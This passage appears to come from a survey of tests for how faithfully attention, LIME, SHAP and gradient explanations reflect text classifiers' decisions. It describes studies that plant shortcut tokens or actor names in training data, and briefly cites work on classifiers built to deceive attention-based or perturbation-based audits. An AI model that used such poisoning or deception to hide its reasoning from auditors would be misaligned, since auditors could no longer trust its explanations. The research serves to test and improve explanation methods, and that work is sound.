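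*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) alters attention in language models for a different purpose, to test token rankings from various explanation methods. It blocks every position from attending to a chosen token, which leaves the token in the text but hides it from the rest of the model. Unlike deletion, this does not shift the positions of the other tokens. Because the block applies to all positions, it also prevents the traces through which a word can still influence a BiLSTM after its attention weight is removed. The experiment in effect removes the word itself, and its result depends on how the model handles a text with a gap.

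## Tests in which the important words are known in advance

Researchers can plant a made-up token in some training texts and let it decide their labels, so that they know which token a faithful explanation of those texts should rank first. They don't have this known answer when they compare methods with one another or replace attention weights. The difficulty is making sure that the classifier relies on the planted token.

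### Planting a shortcut and checking that the classifier uses it

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, took texts at random from an existing dataset, inserted special tokens and set each label to whatever the tokens dictated, regardless of what the text said. Adding these examples made the dataset 20% larger. The other texts kept their labels, so the classifier also had to learn the ordinary task. There were three kinds of shortcut:

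- **One token.** The token *#0* means label 0, and *#1* means label 1.
- **Token in context.** *#0* and *#1* decide the label only if a third special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both *#0* and *#1* are in the text, and whichever comes first decides the label.

The two-token shortcuts imitate a known fault of real classifiers. BERT models trained on IMDb reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", and the *3* means nothing without the words after it.

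Two checks show whether the classifier relies on the shortcut. First, it must correctly classify nearly every text in a test set where all texts contain the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues' classifiers all scored at least 99.7%. Second, a classifier of the same design, trained only on the original data, must do no better than chance on that test set. These classifiers all scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label.

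These checks are weaker for the two-token shortcuts. A classifier that relied on *#0* or *#1* and ignored the third token would pass both. To discourage this, Bastings and colleagues also put single special tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels, but neither check measures whether that worked. If it didn't, a method that correctly ranked the third token low would be scored as wrong.

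### Which methods found the planted tokens

The main measure is precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method puts at the top of its ranking:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(\mathbf{x})\cap \text{planted}(\mathbf{x})|}{k}$$

$D$ is the test set and $k$ is the number of planted tokens in the shortcut, either 1 or 2. A method that always finds one token of a pair and misses the other scores 0.5. The table gives averages over three datasets: film-review sentences, IMDb reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The LSTM is a BiLSTM with an attention layer. Integrated gradients used mask tokens as the baseline for BERT and zero vectors for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 altered copies, with an unknown-word token in place of each removed word.

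| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

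A random ranking scored at most 0.1. The best method for BERT, the plain length of the gradient, was the worst for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. LIME was never far behind on single tokens and had the highest average over both models, 0.84 compared with 0.79 for the length of the gradient. Someone who doesn't know which method suits a classifier would therefore do reasonably well with LIME, unless the shortcut involves two tokens in a long text. For the token-in-context shortcut in IMDb reviews, finding both planted tokens with BERT meant going down to the 97th token, on average, in LIME's ranking, but only to the second in the ranking by gradient length.

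Methods that did well on single-token shortcuts did not necessarily do well on pairs of tokens. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM but scored 0.35 on the token-in-context shortcut in IMDb reviews.

Settings that papers often mention only in passing mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking the gradient's length lowered precision for BERT from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46. On the ordered pair in film-review sentences, integrated gradients scored 0.71 for BERT with mask tokens as the baseline and 0.14 with padding tokens. For single tokens in the Wikipedia comments, LIME's precision for BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. Deleting words usually worked less well than replacing them with the unknown-word token. These figures come from one training run per classifier,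 so small differences between them mean little.

### Attention weights and words the classifier needs

Bastings and colleagues did not test attention weights, although their LSTM had them. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested them in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, so the original text was useless for predicting them. Then they changed every article (*a*, *an* or *the*) to *the* in the reviews labelled positive and to *a* in those labelled negative. A BiLSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy on 1,000 test reviews, which is practically impossible without using the articles.

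Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their share of the attention averaged 10.3% over 11 training runs. A developer looking at a heatmap of these weights would see almost no sign that the classifier relied on articles.

The encoder is probably part of the reason, since it mixes evidence from each article into the vectors of neighbouring words. Models could still find the cue. Zhou and colleagues also trained models that first select a few words and then classify from those words alone, and most of these selected almost nothing but articles.

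In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review depended on the label and those in the other half did not. When the informative articles were in the first half, one training run produced a classifier that gave them almost all of its attention. Further runs on the same data did not reproduce this result. The informative articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. When they were in the second half, they received 12.0%, about as much as the uninformative articles.

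Attention can also concentrate on the words that determine the label. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on Wikipedia biographies that they had labelled as male or female using only the pronouns. A BiLSTM classified every biography correctly with the pronouns and 63% without them. Under ordinary training, it placed 96.8% of its attention on gender words, which made up 7.6% of the text. The pronouns determined the label, as the articles did in the beer reviews, so the importance of the cue does not explain the different outcomes. A user who sees only the heatmap cannot tell whether it highlights the words that determined the label.

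For BERT, how well attention identified the important words also depended on how the heads were combined. Pruthi and colleagues tested a BERT classifier that distinguished surgeons from other physicians. Gender words received 13.9% of the CLS token's attention when averaged over the heads, but 99.7% in the head that attended to them most. The researchers had modified this BERT so that gender words and other words could not exchange information before reaching CLS, which makes it a favourable case for attention.

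None of these experiments compares raw attention with LIME on the same classifier. Zhou and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP only on bird photographs. SHAP did best, but it placed only 69% of its attribution in the altered regions, which covered 40% of the image on average.

### Actor names in a language model

Natural cues are less reliable than made-up tokens, and a classifier weighs them against the rest of the text. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested a case closer to this situation. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to answer a prompt with one of two label letters, and inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. With the names in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they contained the "negative" actor's name. In a separate test with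 the names in 0.1% of reviews, a name that matched the label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by four points.

In such a model the name matters in many reviews without always deciding the label, so no one knows its correct rank in a particular review. Eshuijs and colleagues instead put either the planted name or a random one into the same review and checked whether an explanation scored the planted name higher. They compared LIME, integrated gradients and a method of their own, which adds up attention weights multiplied by what they carry:

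$$\text{score}_i=\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\alpha^{h}_{i}\,u^{h}_{i}$$

The set $\mathcal{H}$ contains the heads that push the output strongly towards one label. $\alpha^h_i$ is the attention weight from the last token to position $i$ in head $h$, and $u^h_i$ is how far the value at that position would move the output between the two labels. Their product, attention times value, also determines the output of a one-layer classifier.

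The new method and LIME both separated planted from random names better than integrated gradients did. The new method left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to set a threshold, and it needed one forward pass, while LIME used 3,000. The new method had an advantage because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same names. They warn that it scores positions, so a full stop whose position holds information from the whole sentence could look important in itself.

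The experiment does show that individual attention heads can reveal a shortcut. One head gave planted names more weight than random ones and moved the output towards the associated label. When Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the heads with the strongest effect on the label, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, while accuracy on the original reviews barely changed. This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap because the method intervenes in the model and takes the values into account.

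GPT-2 is far smaller than the language models people now prompt for labels. Other recent tests with known answers also don't cover attention-based or perturbation-based explanations of text classification by these larger models. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) included Llama 3, but its task was choosing a singular or plural verb, with the verb's subject as the correct explanation, and it left out both kinds of method. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) tested nine methods on images, tables and time series, but not on text.

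### Texts joined from sentences of different classes

Another way to create a known answer, without retraining the classifier, is to mix sentences from different texts. If a text combines sentences from positive and negative reviews, the evidence for "positive" should be in the sentences from the positive reviews. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) joined ten random sentences at a time and had a classifier label the result. An explanation scored a hit if the word it ranked highest came from a text of the predicted class.

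The first test used Yelp reviews with two classes and newsgroup posts with twenty, with five recurrent or convolutional classifiers trained on each. The explanation methods included leave-one-out and a variant of LIME that runs the classifier on stretches of one to six consecutive words, which keeps the word order intact. The table's last column comes from a second test, in which four recurrent models predicted whether the next verb was singular or plural. The word ranked most important should have been the verb's subject. The table shows averages over the classifiers.

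| Method | Yelp | Newsgroups | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME variant | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Deleting seven words at a time | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Deleting one word | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Replacing one word with zeros | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Length of gradient | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Random word | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

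The random score for Yelp is above one half because the classifier usually chooses the class that most of the words come from. Deleting seven words at a time helped in the joined texts, probably because several words there supported the same label. For verbs, deletion damaged the grammar the model needed, and replacing a word with zeros worked better. Picking the last word scored 0.67 on verbs. The LIME variant did worse than that because a six-word stretch often doesn't contain both the subject and the end of the sentence. The best way to perturb a text depends on the distance between the words the model combines.

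Poerner and colleagues also ran the LIME variant using only the classifier's labels, which may be all that a commercial interface provides. Its scores fell to 0.82 on Yelp and 0.80 on newsgroups, but it kept most of its advantage over choosing a random word.

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, applied the idea to DistilBERT, with stricter scoring. Their "textual mosaics" contain two or four texts, half of them from the class to be explained. The score uses all the credit that a method assigns, not just its top word:

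$$\text{TextFocus}=\frac{P_{\text{in}}+N_{\text{out}}}{P_{\text{in}}+N_{\text{in}}+P_{\text{out}}+N_{\text{out}}}$$

$P$ is the sum of the positive scores and $N$ is the sum of the absolute values of the negative scores, taken either inside or outside the texts of that class. Each text's sum is divided by its length. Positive scores should fall inside those texts and negative scores outside them. A method that scores tokens at random gets about 0.5.

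| Method | Film-review sentences | IMDb | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Integrated gradients did best overall, though LIME was slightly ahead on IMDb. The plain gradient's failure is weak evidence about gradients in general, because Mariotti and colleagues averaged the gradient's entries, and that version also failed for BERT in Bastings and colleagues' test. DeepLIFT's result does contrast with its high scores on recurrent networks, which is another sign that a method's quality does not transfer from one model design to another.

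Two methods can apparently identify the same passage as decisive and still rank its words very differently. Neely and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.11 between LIME and integrated gradients for DistilBERT on IMDb, yet in the mosaics both methods assigned most of their credit to the right review.

Neither study tested attention, and TextFocus could not have scored it fairly, because attention weights have no sign and do not depend on the class. In a mosaic with two classes, if 70% of the length-adjusted weight falls on the positive text, the score is 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative". Mariotti and colleagues score every class in each mosaic, so attention would average exactly 0.5 whether or not the weights fell on important words.

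The important words are known with less certainty in joined texts than in texts with planted tokens. A positive review may contain a critical sentence, and many sentences contain no evidence. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparison between methods more than the absolute scores. Mariotti and colleagues reduced the problem by using only texts that the classifier labelled correctly when given separately. A mosaic is also an unusual input for a classifier trained on single reviews, although repeating a sentence in different positions barely changed the ranking of its tokens.

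### How far a planted answer can be trusted

Tests with planted tokens give the most certainty about which words matter to the classifier, but the evidence they use is artificial. A token like *#0* occurs nowhere else in the language, and the classifier learns it only as a signal. Evidence in natural text consists of many weak hints that support or contradict each other. Precision already drops when there are two planted tokens instead of one, which suggests that scores on natural text would be lower still.

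The classifier may also combine the planted token with the rest of the text. When a token that means "positive" appears in an enthusiastic review, both support the same label, so the words of praise may also contribute to the prediction. Bastings and colleagues repeated their test using only texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, and got very similar results. Such overlap is therefore unlikely to explain the methods' failures, at least for shortcuts as strong as theirs.

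Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish what determines the label in the data from what the model uses. They therefore treat the change in the model's output when a component is removed as that component's correct importance. This standard is based on the model, but it also makes leave-one-out correct by definition, so it would be a poor basis for judging whether perturbation methods are better than other methods.

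Most of these tests check whether an explanation misses important words, not whether it credits unimportant ones. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) describes the reverse test, in which an uninformative word such as *peach* appears in test sentences of one class but was not a cue in training. An explanation that credits *peach* would seem to find a reason in the data that the classifier did not use. However, an unfamiliar word can still affect a classifier's output, so this test too needs a check that the classifier ignores the word.

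For developers, these tests may be most useful for checking an explanation method before applying it to the real model. Zhou and colleagues recommend first training a version of the model that must use a known cue, then trying the method on that version. If LIME with 100 copies misses a planted token in a toxicity classifier, the developer can raise the number of copies until it finds the token. Developers can't choose settings this way with ordinary texts, because they don't know in advance which words matter to the model.

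### Classifiers built to mislead

These tests all assume that nobody designed the classifier to defeat the explanation. Pruthi and colleagues built classifiers that give little attention to words they demonstrably use. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that classifiers can also be built to mislead those two methods. So neither attention weights nor perturbation-based scores are enough for an audit when the model's builder has a reason to hide something.

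An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on particular words can test them directly, for example by changing *she* to *he* throughout biographies and comparing the outputs. Zhou and colleagues recommend such paired texts for cues that are known beforehand, but point out that nobody can anticipate every cue a classifier might have learned.

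## Tests that remove the words an explanation ranks highest

Removal tests work on any existing classifier and on ordinary texts, whereas tests with planted tokens usually need a specially trained classifier. A researcher deletes or masks the words that an explanation ranks highest, runs the classifier again and records how far its confidence falls. Unlike erasing attention weights inside the model, this removes a word before the encoder can copy its content to other positions.

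### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets, proposed two measures that later studies have widely adopted. Write $m(\mathbf{x})$ for the probability that the classifier gives to the label it predicted, $\mathbf{r}$ for the words an explanation selects, and $\mathbf{x}\setminus\mathbf{r}$ for the text without them:

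$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(\mathbf{x})-m(\mathbf{x}\setminus\mathbf{r}), \qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(\mathbf{x})-m(\mathbf{r})$$

A good explanation should score high on comprehensiveness, because removing the words the classifier relied on should lower its confidence. It should score low on sufficiency, because keeping only those words should leave the confidence almost unchanged.

In the three-token classifier, a logistic function would turn the score of 0.40 into a probability of 0.60 for "positive". An explanation that selects one word then gets these results:

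| Selected word | Methods that rank it first | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *film* | Attention weights | 0.69 | −0.09 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| *wonderful* | Leave-one-out, LIME, Shapley values | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.88 | −0.28 |

*Wonderful* does better on both measures. The negative comprehensiveness of *film* means that the classifier became more confident without it.

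An evaluation needs both measures because words can duplicate each other. If *dreadful* and *awful* each justify the label, an explanation that selects only *dreadful* may have a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness will also be about 0. The results also depend on how many words the explanation may select, so DeYoung and colleagues average the changes from selecting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

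### LIME and SHAP against attention

DeYoung and colleagues applied the measures to a classifier that combines the two designs behind most of this debate. BERT passes its vectors to a BiLSTM, and an attention layer averages the BiLSTM's output. The table gives the results for film reviews, claims to check against a source, and sentence pairs in which the first may imply or contradict the second.

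| Method | Reviews: compr. | Reviews: suff. | Claims: compr. | Claims: suff. | Pairs: compr. | Pairs: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random scores | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME beat attention on both measures on all seven datasets, although the difference in sufficiency on film reviews was negligible. Attention was clearly better than random scores only on film reviews. On the other six datasets, its comprehensiveness was at most 0.024 above random, and on sentence pairs its top words alone preserved the prediction less well than random words did. This classifier mixes information between tokens in BERT and again in the BiLSTM before they reach the attention layer, which probably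 explains much of attention's poor performance.

SHAP also beat attention in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto, 2026), which tested four relatives of BERT fine-tuned on IMDb reviews and on Twitter posts that may contain hate speech. Firmawan and Darnoto masked the one, three or five top-ranked tokens in 200 texts from each dataset and measured the average change in the classifier's confidence. In all 24 comparisons, masking the tokens SHAP ranked highest changed confidence more than masking those attention ranked highest, by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8. The table gives the change in percent, for SHAP and then for attention.

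| Classifier | IMDb, 1 token | IMDb, 5 tokens | Hate speech, 1 token | Hate speech, 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 18.4 / 11.3 | 42.7 / 28.4 | 14.2 / 8.7 | 33.8 / 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | 21.3 / 13.2 | 47.1 / 31.7 | 16.8 / 9.4 | 37.4 / 23.5 |
| DistilBERT | 16.9 / 10.8 | 38.5 / 26.1 | 12.6 / 7.9 | 30.2 / 19.7 |
| DeBERTa | 22.8 / 14.1 | 49.3 / 33.2 | 18.1 / 10.2 | 39.8 / 25.1 |

The consistency is impressive, but Firmawan and Darnoto trained each classifier only once, used only the last layer's attention averaged over its heads, and did not remove random words for comparison. They also counted changes in either direction, so a word like *film*, whose removal makes the classifier more confident, is scored as if it had supported the label.

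Some of the figures are hard to believe. Masking the one token SHAP chose in a 231-token review supposedly changed the confidence by 17 to 23 points on average. DeYoung and colleagues found a similar average change for LIME on film reviews when they removed up to half the text. Only 5.8% of the Twitter posts are hate speech, so a classifier that never predicted it would be right 94.2% of the time. The best of the four classifiers was right 91.3% of the time, with a reported F1 of 89.8%. That F1 is too high if it is the macro F1 the paper says it uses. Macro F1 averages over both classes and could not exceed about 76% at this accuracy and class balance.

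Firmawan and Darnoto also tested whether explanations stay stable when the kind of text changes. They ran 50 neutral sentences through the classifiers trained on each dataset and report "consistency" values of 0.55 to 0.64 for SHAP and 0.36 to 0.47 for attention. But they define consistency as the rank correlation between SHAP and attention, which would give one value for both methods together, so it is unclear what the separate values measure.

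El Zini and colleagues used a cruder test of sufficiency to compare perturbation-based methods. They gave eight sentiment classifiers only the words that an explanation had selected and counted how often the classifiers predicted the correct label. LIME's words gave the highest accuracy for all eight. With BERT, accuracy was 93% for LIME's words, 88% for SHAP's and 67% for those of Anchors. For seven classifiers, accuracy also appeared higher with LIME's words than with the full texts, but the full-text accuracies come from IMDb reviews and the explanations from a different set of film-review sentences. The test also counts only correct labels as successes, although the words from a faithful explanation of a wrong decision should lead the classifier to the same wrong label.

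### Gradients against perturbation

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, is the broadest of the earlier comparisons, but it doesn't include attention. They explained the decisions of BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN) on film reviews, tweets and sentence pairs, with five training runs for each. To measure faithfulness, they masked tokens in steps of 10%, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and recorded how fast the classifier's F1 fell.

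They combined this test with four others. One measures agreement with words that people had marked, and another measures how well the scores predict the classifier's confidence. The other two measure whether similar internal activations lead to similar explanations, one across training runs and the other across texts. The table shows the combined scores, which run from 0 to 1, averaged over the three datasets.

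| Method | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (length) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Gradient (length) | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Occlusion | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Random scores | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Both gradient methods give each token a vector, either the gradient itself or the gradient multiplied entry by entry with the input vector. "Length" means that the token's score is the length of this vector. When the researchers averaged the vector's entries instead, the result of gradient times input for BERT fell from 0.74 to 0.37. Averaging similarly hurt the plain gradient in Bastings and colleagues' test.

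The combined scores measure more than faithfulness, but Atanasova and colleagues report that gradient-based methods also did best in the masking test. They call LIME, occlusion and the Shapley estimate "considerably less faithful". Those three methods were better at predicting the classifier's confidence, as one would expect, because they calculate their scores from changes in confidence.

DeYoung and colleagues found the opposite order to Atanasova and colleagues, with LIME ahead of gradients on comprehensiveness in six of seven datasets. The two studies differ in so many ways that the cause is hard to identify. DeYoung and colleagues measure the probability of a label and stop after removing half the tokens. Atanasova and colleagues measure F1 on a whole dataset and continue until no tokens are left, so their results also depend on how well a method ranks unimportant words. Whether gradients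 or LIME scores higher evidently depends on such details, and neither study supports a general ranking.

### Whether the top word supports the label

Comprehensiveness averages over many words, which can hide a word that counts against the label at the very top of the ranking. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, examine only the top word. They take the word $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, $w(x^*)$, and remove it from the text. The explanation fails if

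$$w(x^*)\cdot\big(m(\mathbf{x})-m(\mathbf{x}\setminus x^*)\big)<0$$

Removing a word should lower the classifier's confidence if the word's score is positive and raise it if the score is negative. Attention weights are always positive, so they fail this test whenever removing the top word makes the classifier more confident. This happens in the three-token text, where removing *film* raises the probability of "positive" from 0.60 to 0.69.

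Liu and colleagues tested classifiers with a recurrent or convolutional encoder and a single attention layer. They removed the highest-ranked word in three ways (deleting it, masking it and blocking attention to it) and averaged the results. The table shows how often each score failed.

| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% |
| Weight times sign of gradient | 16% | 18% |
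| Weight times size of gradient | 15% | 7% |
| Weight times gradient | 2% | 3% |

Someone who takes the darkest word in a heatmap as a reason for the label would therefore be wrong about its direction in nearly a third of these decisions. The paper attributes this mainly to attention weights having no negative scores, but much of the error arises because attention ranks the wrong word highest. Weight times the size of the gradient has no negative scores either, yet it failed only half as often on Yelp and a quarter as often on news. In the three-token text, it selects *wonderful*, which does support the label, so the missing sign causes no error.

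Scores that use gradients could also fail the test in larger models. On Yelp and on film-review sentences, almost every method failed more often as Liu and colleagues added layers to the classifier. They tested transformers only on questions about images. The test is limited because it measures only the direction in which the probability changes, so an explanation can fail over a word whose removal changes the probability by 0.001 just as it can over a decisive word.

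### Language models and random sets of words

Removing words nearly always changes a prediction somewhat, so a drop in confidence means little without a comparison. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare the words an explanation selects with 50 random sets of the same size. They keep the top 20% of the tokens, alter the rest and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{s(\text{selected words kept})-s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{whole text})-s(\text{empty text})}$$

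Here $s$ is the model's score for its prediction. The win rate is the share of random sets whose retention is lower. An explanation that does no better than chance has a win rate of about 50%.

One test deletes the unselected tokens, and another replaces them with tokens from other texts, excluding tokens that would suggest a label. In the example "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", the selected words are *gorgeous* and *seductive*. The model's score is 0.78 for the whole phrase and 0.50 for an empty text. Deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive", with a score of 0.72, a retention of 0.79 and a win rate of 92%. Replacement gives "gorgeous a seductive an", with a score of 0.61, a retention of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

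Basu and Chakraborty applied the test to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks with 500 texts each. They averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads. The table gives attention's win rates in percent, first with deletion and then with replacement.

| Model | Film-review sentences | IMDb | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
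| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

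Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%. This is lenient, since such an explanation can still lose to nearly four in ten random sets. By this standard, attention works well for some tasks in some models and is close to useless in others. Qwen's attention finds important words in long reviews, while GPT-2's does worse there than random choice.

For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the win rate of attention fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement. Gradients stayed near 83% in both cases, so the choice between deletion and replacement decided which method looked better. This is an extreme case, but even for the three tasks with short texts, where more than half of the win rates moved by 2.4 points or less, the size of the change varied. Still, in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task, switching from deletion to replacement moved attention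 across the 55% line that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. The win rate of attention also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 43% to 73% across five prompts for film-review sentences in GPT-2.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 results for attention and gradients were below 50%, 14 of them for gradients. Basu and Chakraborty describe the 18 as worse than random, but half of them were between 45% and 50%, which is close to chance. In Llama 3.1, the gradient sometimes ranked the opening *a* of a sentence first and adjectives such as *gorgeous* low, and it then did worse than every random set.

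Attention did better than gradients in 25 of the 28 comparisons with deletion, including all seven on film-review sentences. Most findings for classifiers with a single attention layer are the reverse. The difference may be due as much to this gradient score working badly in these models as to their attention working well. The tests on the seven models did not include perturbation-based explanations, so they do not show how attention compares with LIME or SHAP on these models.

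Basu and Chakraborty found similar variation in six other languages. With deletion, attention's win rate ranged from 16% for GPT-2 on French reviews to 83% for Qwen on German texts. When they translated the English film-review sentences into French, attention's win rate for GPT-2 was 38%, so the choice of texts matters as well as the language.

### Texts unlike the training data

All these tests run the classifier on texts with words missing. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) points out that earlier tests delete tokens or replace them with fixed values, and argues for altered texts that still resemble the training data. A classifier is not trained on incomplete texts, so its response to them may have little to do with which words are missing. Suppose it tends to classify any incomplete text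 as negative. Removing almost any words from a positive review then lowers its confidence, so even a poor explanation gets a high comprehensiveness score. For a negative review, even an explanation that identifies the words it relied on most may score close to zero.

Experiments clearly support this objection. Language models such as GPT-2 never see a mask token in training. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced GPT-2's unselected tokens with an unknown-word token instead of deleting them, attention's win rate on film-review sentences fell from 60% to 13%, and the win rate of gradients fell from 53% to 22%. Their test counts ties as losses, so part of the fall may come from the model giving the same answer to every masked text. Either way, the low win rates reflect how GPT-2 handles the unknown-word token more than they reflect the quality of the explanations.

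Subtracting the score for randomly chosen words is the easiest way to correct for the damage that any deletion does on average. In DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness results, this leaves 0.07 for attention, 0.08 for gradients and 0.13 for LIME on film reviews. On sentence pairs it leaves 0.02, 0.10 and 0.36, so LIME still scores highest on both tasks. A high raw score does not always mean that an explanation beats random choices. When Basu and Chakraborty tested written reasoning steps instead of words, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 on film-review sentences, but the chosen steps beat only 20% of random choices.

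The correction works only if removing the chosen words disrupts the text itself as much as removing random ones. If an explanation tends to select verbs, removing its words may break more sentences than random removal does, which would unfairly improve its score.

Natural replacements deal with the damage directly, but they are hard to make. Basu and Chakraborty present their borrowed tokens as an alternative closer to the training data, and these do preserve the length of a text, but they can still produce phrases no one would write, such as "Gorgeous a seductive an". Borrowed tokens can also hint at a label themselves. In a check of 490 altered texts, 3.7% contained such tokens, although the effect on the win rate was small. The drawback of fluent replacements, as in Anchors, is that a near-synonym hardly changes the output.

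Researchers can also retrain the classifier on altered texts, so that texts with missing words resemble its training data. DeYoung and colleagues contrast their measures with ROAR, a test by Hooker and colleagues that retrains the model for each share of features removed. However, retraining produces a different model. If the negative reviews in a collection contain both *dreadful* and *awful*, a classifier retrained without *dreadful* can learn to use *awful*. Its accuracy then hardly falls, even if the original classifier relied on *dreadful* alone.

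F-Fidelity, a method by Zheng and colleagues, fine-tunes the existing model on altered texts instead of training a new one from scratch. This keeps the model closer to the original but still changes it. Basu and Chakraborty object that an auditor needs to know whether an explanation fits the deployed classifier, not a version that has learned to handle missing words. They also say F-Fidelity takes hours for each dataset, while their own test takes minutes.

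The classifier changes least if its developer trains it on masked texts before putting it into use. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to restore texts in which they had masked a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all. Masking a word to test an explanation then produces the kind of input the model was trained on. They note that fine-tuning on masked texts can give a classifier the same property, which makes masking tests much more trustworthy. An auditor who receives a classifier without this training has to either test it on texts unlike those it was trained on or fine-tune it first, which changes the classifier somewhat.

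### Tests that resemble the method they test

Perturbation-based methods also have a built-in advantage in removal tests. If an explanation may select only one word, its comprehensiveness equals that word's leave-one-out score, so no method can beat leave-one-out, which ranks words by that score. The advantage shrinks when the test removes several words, because leave-one-out gives a low score to a word when other words supply the same evidence. LIME and SHAP remove many words at once, so they already do part of what that test does. In Firmawan and Darnoto's comparison, SHAP hid tokens with each classifier's own tokenizer and the test replaced tokens with that tokenizer's mask token, which probably gave SHAP nearly the largest possible advantage.

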